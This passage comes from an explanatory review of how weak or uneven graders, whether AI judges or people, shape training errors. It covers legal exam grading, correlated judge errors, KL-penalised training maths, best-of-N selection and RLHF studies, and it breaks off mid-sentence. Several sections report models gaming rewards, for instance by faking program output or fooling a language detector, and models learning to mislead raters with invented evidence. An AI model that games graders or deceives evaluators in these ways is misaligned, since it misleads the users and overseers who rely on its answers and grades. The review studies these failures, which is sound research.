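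Difficulty instead affected the verdicts on right answers. Judges rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This fits the pH example, in which a judge that gets the wrong result rejects the right answer. J can therefore be low on hard questions because judges reject more right answers, even if they don't accept more wrong ones.

Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, but how much better depended on the problem's difficulty. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference. On problems of medium difficulty, grading improved steadily with ability, and on the hardest it improved only once the judge had passed a certain level. A stronger judge does not always help. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found cases, including some with answers from strong models, where GPT-4o was no more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering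 out wrong answers. A fixed judge that supplied the reward in training might catch fewer errors as the model improved, though this study trained no models.

### Judges and examiners in law

Two studies in law compare model judges with professional examiners on long written answers. In both, the judge had a grading scheme and a correct solution.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment in a fictional case, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the models' answers.

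| Script by | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three scripts, and GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. For style and language, the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 each time, so they nearly agreed on two of the scripts. They differed most over the law itself. The committee found that the scripts cited provisions that didn't apply and articles that didn't exist, and gave every script zero for its use of legal provisions. The examiners said the scripts had looked legally valid to them too, until they read them closely.

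Three scripts is a very small sample, and the committee knew that AI had written them, which may have made it stricter. But strictness is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 to 77 points, and citing a non-existent article is an error no matter who wrote the script.

The correct legal analysis helped GPT-4o much less than expert answers had helped the judges in finance. A judge can often check a finance answer by comparing a figure with the reference. A legal judgment can cite dozens of provisions, and the correct analysis can't list every provision that would be wrong to cite, so the judge still has to know, or look up, whether each cited provision exists and applies.

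Results from German law are more favourable, at least for answers that people wrote. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) selected three solutions to each of 15 exam cases: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Reviewers who didn't know the source graded each solution three times, and the case's author graded it once. Human graders disagreed widely. The highest and lowest of the three blind grades for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

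With that much disagreement, a fair test is whether a judge differs from the case author more than another reviewer would. To pass, a judge had to be as close to the author's grades as at least three of the five blind reviewers, or closer. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three reviewers on human-written solutions, so it passed. On model-written solutions it matched or beat none, and the correlation between its scores and the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 to 0.64. It tended to disagree with people about presentation and about solutions that reached their result using a different method from the reference solution.

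The pass is uncertain because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the test solutions, and the uncertainty interval around the judge's score of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The evidence for the drop on model-written solutions is somewhat stronger, since all six judges that Nagl and colleagues tested showed it, although they all graded the same few solutions. The drop is also consistent with the finding that judges miss the errors of strong models. A judge used in training grades model-written answers, so a developer who has checked it only against human-written ones may overestimate how well it will do.

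### Why adding judges helps less than expected

If one judge misses an error, another might catch it. When judges are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far this holds for nine models from seven developers. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer.

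The nine judges often made mistakes on the same items. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together, and here it averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

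Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the figure was 1.99.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because that model's errors largely duplicated those of other judges.

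Item difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Some sentence items are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the majority isn't always wrong. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on RewardBench, which has more clear-cut answers.

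Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and correlated at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Better ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for unstable methods that did better on one dataset and worse on another. If experts grade a sample, statistical correction can improve an estimate of a model's average score, but it can't show which unanimous verdicts are wrong.

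Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the models do. The study didn't cover professional fields, so it doesn't show whether judges' errors are more alike in the fields they know least. Nine judges that all leave the ions from water out of the pH calculation will accept the answer 8 as readily as one judge that makes the same mistake.

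## How optimisation turns weak grading into concentrated errors

Nine judges that all accept a pH of 8 do no damage until a developer trains a model on their verdicts. Training can then turn weak grading into concentrated errors in four ways. Random grading mistakes make training favour right answers less strongly. A mistake that the grader always accepts can become more common. When a developer keeps the best-scored of many answers, noisy grades favour answers that scored well by chance. Rewarding some kinds of work may also reduce the model's effort on others. The worked examples use illustrative numbers to show the direction of each effect, not its size in real models.

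### Weak signal

Developers usually limit how far training can change a model. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training then maximises

average reward − b × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where b is the weight of the penalty. A small b lets training change the model a great deal, so 1/b measures how hard training pushes. Rad and colleagues give the solution to this kind of problem: multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/b), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

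Suppose a grader gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and her mistakes are random. A right answer then earns her true positive rate on average, and a wrong answer earns her false positive rate. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by e^(J/b), because J is the difference between the two rates. In logarithms:

new log-odds = starting log-odds + J/b

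If a grader accepts an equal extra share of right and wrong answers, such as 10% of each, J and the result stay the same.

Suppose a model answers equally many questions in tax and chemistry and starts with 40% errors in both, so the odds of a right answer are 60/40, or 1.5. The grader's J is 0.8 in tax and 0.2 in chemistry. With 1/b = 2.5, training multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4 in tax and by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 in chemistry, which leaves 8% errors in tax and 29% in chemistry.

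| Training pressure, 1/b (illustrative) | Errors in tax (J = 0.8) | Errors in chemistry (J = 0.2) | Chemistry's share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 35.3% | 60.5% |
| 2.5 | 8.3% | 28.8% | 77.7% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 19.7% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 8.3% | 99.7% |

Both fields improve, but chemistry's share of the errors rises from 50% to 78% at 1/b = 2.5. A perfect grader would have left about 5% errors in each field, so the whole gap between them is migration. Under stronger pressure the gap eventually narrows, from about 21 percentage points at 1/b = 2.5 to 8 at 1/b = 10, while chemistry's share of the errors keeps rising. Whether more training seems to make things better or worse could therefore depend on which of the two measures is tracked.

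The common update also divides scores by their spread, a step the formula leaves out. A grader who accepts nearly everything produces scores with little spread, so the division makes her signal larger. If the grader accepts 90% of right answers in both fields, the tax signal starts out about three times as strong as the chemistry signal, instead of the four times that J alone would give.

Rad and colleagues predict that, without the penalty, any J above 0 eventually removes all errors and a lower J only slows this down, a result they call "rate, not fate". Chemistry would lag behind tax and then catch up. With the penalty, training settles at an error rate that depends on J, so chemistry never catches up.

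Developers also stop training at some point, which has a similar effect. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems for 1,410 steps without a penalty, and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. The starting model solved about 13% of held-out problems. Training raised this to 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, the trained model solved almost none of them. The kind of mistake also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the only mistakes were rejections of right answers, and 14.6% when they were all acceptances of wrong ones.

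Errors can persist in a field for reasons that have little to do with its graders. If the model starts with 95% errors in a third field, training at 1/b = 2.5 leaves 72% with a grader whose J is 0.8, and 61% even with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues show that this kind of training cannot create a right answer if the model never produces one, because it only changes the probabilities of answers the model already gives.

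### Undetected errors

The J/b formula assumes that grading errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if it also depends on other features of the question or answer. The rate of random errors stays the same throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the model can learn to produce the features that earn undeserved credit.

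Lack of expertise can cause both random and systematic grading errors. A grader who knows she lacks the expertise may guess, which weakens the signal. If she doesn't know what she is missing, she will make the same mistake every time, as the accountant does when she accepts a pH of 8.

A field with three kinds of answer shows what happens next. Suppose that the model starts with 60% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader can detect and 10% wrong answers that she can't. She gives 1 to right answers, 0 to detectable errors and 1 to undetectable ones. At 1/b = 2.5, training multiplies the two rewarded groups by e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 before rescaling:

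| Kind of answer (illustrative) | Reward | Before training | After training, 1/b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 60% | 82.8% |
| Detectably wrong | 0 | 30% | 3.4% |
| Undetectably wrong | 1 | 10% | 13.8% |
| Undetectable errors as a share of all errors | – | 25% | 80% |

The model makes far fewer errors overall, but undetectable errors become more common, both as a share of errors and as a share of all answers. Further training would not get the error rate below about 14%, because the grader's marks don't distinguish the remaining right answers from the remaining wrong ones. Her false positive rate has risen from 25% to 80%, although she grades exactly as she did before. A developer who measured her J before training would have found 0.75, but it is now 0.20.

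The problem gets worse if right answers earn less than undetectable errors. The accountant can't follow the calculation behind the correct pH of 6.98, so she might mark that answer down, or reject it three times in ten. Suppose right answers earn 0.7 on average and the other rewards stay the same.

| Training pressure, 1/b (illustrative) | Right | Detectably wrong | Undetectably wrong | Average reward | J |
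|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 0.70 | about 0 |
| 5 | 57% | 1% | 42% | 0.82 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 23% | under 1% | 77% | 0.93 | −0.30 |

Accuracy rises at first because training mostly removes detectable errors. It keeps rising only while a right answer gets a higher reward than the average answer. Once the average reward passes 0.7, training starts replacing right answers with undetectable errors, and accuracy falls to 23% while the reward keeps climbing. This fits Rad and colleagues' rule that accuracy rises when J is positive and falls when it is negative, but the rule applies to J at each moment. Here J started at 0.45 and fell below 0 as undetectable errors became more common. If the same starting J had come from random errors, the same optimisation pressure would have left under 1% of answers wrong.

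In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out in general when reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that the data a developer sees during training are not generally enough to detect accepted errors. In the version of the example where right answers and undetectable errors both earn 1, every reward and training chart would be the same if the 60% were wrong and the 10% right. The developer therefore needs some outside information about correctness, such as an expert's audit of a sample of answers. Moya and colleagues use such audits to build a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for the errors.

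Egashira and colleagues tested systematic grading errors by training two small models to add and subtract long decimals. In one version, the grading program also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and then mostly did the calculation properly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program and make up the program's output. Gupta and Joshi give the final scores as 85.6% with accurate grading, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

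The difference depends on whether each word tends to appear in good or poor answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing the rewarded feature are, judged by the true grades. Features that were common at the start and tended to appear in poor answers led to collapse. When common features tended to appear in good answers, accuracy improved and then stalled below the level that accurate grading reached. Rare features that tended to appear in poor answers usually died out, because the model seldom produced them and so was seldom rewarded for them.

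For strong acids such as hydrochloric acid, which split up completely in water, taking the negative logarithm of the concentration gives very nearly the right pH at ordinary concentrations, but the wrong pH when the acid is extremely dilute. Over a whole set of questions about strong acids, using this shortcut probably has a positive conditional advantage. Training on the accountant's verdicts would then be more likely to produce a plateau than a collapse. At that plateau, the model would be reliable on strong acids at ordinary concentrations and consistently wrong on very dilute ones.

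Low error rates in grading offer limited protection. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the program accepted wrong answers close enough to the true one, and the models' accuracy plateaued. When the program accepted them only on one side of the true answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

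Systematically rejecting right answers does less harm, because a model can often learn to avoid the rejection. When the program rejected everything written in English, one model switched to Chinese and caught up, but the other fooled the language detector. If a grader rejects every answer in a field, the model can't learn to avoid rejection, because it learns nothing from equal scores.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests did not become more common during training. Their share stayed flat in two families of models and drifted down in a third. This limits how far the three-outcome example can be relied on. Such tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs and seldom reject right ones, so the example predicts only a modest rise, like the one from 10% to 14%, but it doesn't predict a fall. The averages did hide some concentration, because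 close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these clustered on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

### Selection

Developers can also use grades to choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer may show that answer to the user or use it as an example for further training.

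Suppose the true quality of the answers to a question follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The grader's score is the true quality plus random noise, whose standard deviation is 0.5 in a field she knows and 2 in one she doesn't. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an approximation of √(2 log N) for the highest of N draws when N is large, so this number grows very slowly as N increases.

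| Grading noise (illustrative) | Spread of scores | Apparent gain, best of 16 | Share of score variance due to quality | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.97 | 80% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.95 | 20% | 0.79 |

The apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers is 1.77 times the spread of the scores. The true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. In the field the grader doesn't know, selection appears to help twice as much as in the field she knows, but it actually helps half as much. Drawing more answers is an inefficient remedy, because it would take nearly 3,000 in the unfamiliar field to match the true gain from 16 in the familiar one.

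*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's true value tends to fall short of its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. With three options of equal true value, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with ten it is 1.54.

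*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large. This difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

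Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. If three options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) published this figure as a correction to the 0.22 in their original article.

Grading errors affect which answer a grader picks only when they differ between answers to the same question, so errors shared by all the answers do much less harm. If she overrates all 16 answers by the same amount, she still picks the same one.

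Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. In the example, a developer would multiply each score's difference from the average by 0.8 in the strong field and 0.2 in the weak one. This would correct the impression that the weak field had improved more, but it wouldn't produce better answers, because adjusting all the scores for a question in the same way leaves their order unchanged.

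Training has the same problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimising against a predictive model, even a very accurate one, can exploit the model's errors and produce a policy that looks much better than it is. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while RLHF with a KL penalty also depends on the distances between them. For example, a grader that gave every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.49 would select perfectly, but a model trained on its scores would learn very slowly.

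Choosing the best-scored answer always helps at least a little when the noise is purely random, as in the example, but it can do harm when the errors are systematic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that choosing from more answers can make it easier to find ones that exploit a reward model's mistakes. If the grader in the earlier example always gives 0.7 to right answers and 1 to undetectable errors, choosing the better of two answers raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. Choosing the best of 16 lowers it to about 19%, because a batch of 16 usually contains at least one undetectable error, which gets the highest score.

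### Diverted effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a related problem, in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well.

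Whether that happens depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where uncertainty about the measurements costs nothing, the best bonus for teaching basic skills is

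bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and k is the amount of effort teachers take away from thinking skills for each unit they add to basic skills. If both values are 1 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what basic skills alone would justify. If k is 1, the best bonus is zero. If the tasks are complements and k is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding basic skills then also improves the teaching of thinking skills.

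*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argued that concentrating on measurable tasks may worsen an AI's performance on unmeasurable ones. Wang and Huang (2026) turned this into a formal result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an AI divides a fixed amount of effort between several kinds of quality, only some of which the graders evaluate. The AI responds partly to the graders and partly to what the developer really values, and it puts too little effort into the kinds of quality the graders leave out.

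Suppose the developer values two kinds of quality equally, but the graders see only one. The model gives equal weight to the graders' rewards and the developer's true values, so visible quality counts for 1 and invisible quality for 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model puts 80% of its effort into visible quality, although an even split would be best for the developer. Visible quality is then 26% higher than under an even split, and invisible quality is 37% lower.

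Wang and Huang call this outcome a structural equilibrium that no training method can avoid. But the proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and a trained model differs from a teacher in ways that affect errors in different fields.

A teacher's hours are limited, so an hour spent on spelling can't be spent on another subject. A model answers tax and chemistry questions separately, so a longer tax answer takes nothing away from a chemistry answer. The fields can still compete during training, for example for a small model's parameters, but they don't necessarily do so.

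A model also doesn't dislike effort or withhold it unless paid. Wang and Huang reply that the model only needs to behave as if it were dividing up a budget, which is how economists usually defend theories of this kind. That defence would be reasonable if the predictions held, but the paper leaves the tests for future work. The two theories also differ on fields with no useful grades, where the J/b formula predicts an unchanged error rate and the diverted-effort theory predicts a higher one.

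Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should set pay when the worker will respond to it. Much of their answer relies on workers being willing to do some work for a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent in a model is what it learned in pre-training, which the KL penalty helps to preserve. By this analogy, a developer who can't grade chemistry might do better to train less hard on tax. But this makes sense only if training on tax damages chemistry. Training can sometimes damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training on uncorrected noisy grades lowered a small Llama model's score on a science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

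The analogy works better within a single answer. When an answer's length is limited, a paragraph of reassurance leaves less room to check the calculation, and raters who can judge only the reassurance will favour it. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy in much the same way. The analogy may also fit the developers better than the model, because engineers have limited hours and an incentive to spend them on improvements that raise the grades.

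### What shared parameters change

The calculations so far assume a separate model for each field. But the same parameters produce the answers in every field, so training in one changes behaviour in the others. A tax grader who rewards the model for checking whether its result is plausible may teach it to do the same in chemistry. That could be enough to fix the pH answer, since diluting an acid can't make it alkaline and a plausibility check may catch that error.

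In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the fields would then be complements. Wang and Huang also allow for this, saying that unevaluated kinds of quality may "free-ride" on effort put into related, evaluated ones, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

Suppose each of the two earlier fields, with J values of 0.8 and 0.2, gets part of its push from the other field's grades.

| Share of the push from the other field (illustrative, 1/b = 2.5) | Errors in tax | Errors in chemistry | Chemistry's share of all errors |
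|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 29% | 78% |
| A quarter | 12% | 22% | 65% |
| Half | 16% | 16% | 50% |

Chemistry improves and tax gets worse, because both weak and strong grading signals carry over between the fields. The average error rate falls from about 19% to 16%. If half of the optimisation pressure on each field comes from the other, errors are no longer concentrated in one field, even though the grading is as uneven as before.

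Some evidence suggests that carry-over can be strong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy by only about four points, although another model collapsed when the rewards on 30% were reversed.

Carry-over from other fields helps less with undetected errors. Good habits learned elsewhere can persist when the grading signal is weak, but a grader who prefers the wrong answer trains the model against them. In the example where right answers earn 0.7 and undetectable errors earn 1, those habits would have to outweigh a 0.3 difference in reward for the model to favour right answers. Some errors also come from missing facts, which general habits can't supply, so a model that always checks its arithmetic may still cite a repealed statute.

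Carry-over can also spread mistakes. If chemistry graders reward tidy, confident answers even when they are wrong, the model may start giving such answers in tax, where the accountant would catch many of the errors. The habit would be most likely to persist in other fields with weak graders. Carry-over could therefore narrow the gap between a well-graded field and a weakly graded one, while increasing errors across several weakly graded fields.

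### When each effect concentrates errors

None of the effects follows from low expertise alone. Each also depends on the kind of grading error and on how the developer trains.

| Effect | Concentrates errors in the weak field when | Has little effect when |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Errors are mostly random, J is lower there than elsewhere, and a KL penalty or a limited budget stops training from making up the difference | J stays above 0 and training continues for long enough without a penalty, or good habits carry over from other fields |
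| Undetected errors | The grader consistently accepts a mistake that the model already makes fairly often, and above all when she scores it higher than the right answer | The model almost never makes the mistake, or stricter graders elsewhere penalise the same habit strongly enough |
| Selection | Noise differs more between answers to the same question there than in other fields | The grader misjudges all answers to a question by the same amount, or the developer doesn't select answers by score |
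| Diverted effort | Fields compete for something limited, such as model capacity or the developers' time | Training in a well-graded field also improves the weak one |

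## Whether training on human judgments moves errors

Researchers can test whether human grading moves errors by training one model on people's judgments and another on the truth, then comparing their mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, came close to this test and had real people check the results. Other researchers later found serious faults in its reading experiment. Neither team varied how much the raters knew about a field.

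### Reading and programming against the clock

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs for algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as right only if it passed every test, and each puzzle had 34 tests on average.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on arguments about the stories, and the other on 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they observed how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward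 had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes per answer. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

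| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise doesn't come from the model failing on different questions. The raters didn't get lazier either, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

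About half of the reading answers were right, so J is about 1 minus twice the error rate. J therefore fell from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the reward from verdicts on arguments, and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the earlier example of undetected errors, the raters stayed the same and J fell because the answers changed.

Training also changed the kind of error. Raters often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes. In one case, its wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. In reading tasks, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing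 evidence. These cases are hand-picked, but the trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read by two standard measures of code complexity.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did when the reward imitated human judgment. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made errors harder to catch. On the reading task, though, this reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so the model never learned to argue well and raters often marked themselves unsure. Part of the difference may therefore arise because the model wasn't rewarded for arguing.

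### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had meant to build on the experiment but found problems in its code. Both reward models scored each argument from the question, the two answers and the argument, without receiving the story. They could therefore reward an argument that sounded right but couldn't check it against the story. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of a story, out of about 5,000 on average. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still settled the questions, it judged about 86–88% of the examples unanswerable.

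Under these conditions, the model could learn to persuade but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, some choosing A and others B.

They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

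To test how much the stories mattered, they kept the newer model but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the stories. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but it did not fall here. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, while the fall in accuracy seems to have depended on some other feature of the original set-up.

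The repair may also have made the grader better at spotting invented evidence. The new prompts describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. Invented quotations had helped persuade raters in the original study, so this check could account for part of the result.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They ran no new study with human raters, so it is unknown how often people would accept the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Those errors, though fewer, could be harder to catch than the ones before training.

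This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not expect this to explain most of the effect, but they did not fix and rerun the experiment.

The original authors replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this choice, and that judges in the earlier research it followed had other information to use.

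The reply has some merit, since a hurried rater does miss much of a story. But before training, raters with three minutes were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. They were therefore getting some information from the story, which the reward model did not have.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce this behaviour when raters see only part of what happened. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers. On a test called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with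 true statements).

### Missing information is not missing expertise

The accountant grading the pH answer lacks knowledge, whereas the raters in the reading task had too little time and the reward models were not given the story. The programming task required more skill, but all its raters were experienced Python programmers. Wen and colleagues did not include raters of varying ability, which they list as a limitation.

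The two studies therefore show that flawed grading can make errors harder to catch within a task, at least in the original set-up. They don't show that errors move towards fields where raters know less. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a trained model's errors across fields by how much its human raters knew about each one. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) also studied unreliable feedback in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, but theirs came from small language models and people short of time.

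The MultiPref dataset contains 5,323 prompts, with four judgments of each pair of answers from workers with different levels of expertise. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to study how the strength of people's preferences can improve a reward model. A developer could instead use it to train one model on the experts' choices and another on everyone else's, then compare their errors by field.

### Simulated raters with different strengths

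The study closest to a comparison by field uses simulated annotators. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice questions, each labelled by one of three annotators. A reliable annotator gave the right answer 90% of the time and an unreliable one 10%. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 780 million parameters.

| Questions | Options | True labels | Two of three annotators reliable | One of three reliable | One of three reliable, annotators weighted |
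|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 4 | 64.8% | 58.0% | 53.7% | 57.6% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 4 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| Riddles (RiddleSense) | 5 | 67.8% | 61.5% | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 3 | 71.3% | 56.0% | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 2 | 77.8% | 75.1% | 26.3% | 76.5% |

Within each row, the questions and the starting model are the same, so the labels caused the differences. Less reliable labels always produced a less accurate model.

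The drop on PIQA is far larger than the others. With one reliable annotator, about 63% of the labels were wrong in every row. When questions had several wrong options, the wrong labels were spread among them, so the right answer remained the most common label. PIQA questions have only one wrong option, so all the wrong labels went to that option and the model learned to prefer it. This fits the earlier distinction between random and systematic grading errors.

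The last column shows the benefit of estimating how reliable each annotator is and giving less weight to the unreliable ones. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested this on real crowdworkers who had labelled whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. They picked the 150 workers who agreed most often with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, ordinary training gave 84.7% accuracy, weighting gave 92.4%, and training on correct labels gave 96.3%.

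In another experiment, they trained one model on three sets of questions, with annotators who were reliable on some sets and unreliable on others. This is close to the case of the accountant and the chemist. But every set had the same mix of good and bad annotators, so no set corresponded to the weakly graded field. The annotators also chose among fixed options, whereas raters in RLHF judge answers the model wrote.

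### Weighting raters by what they know

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

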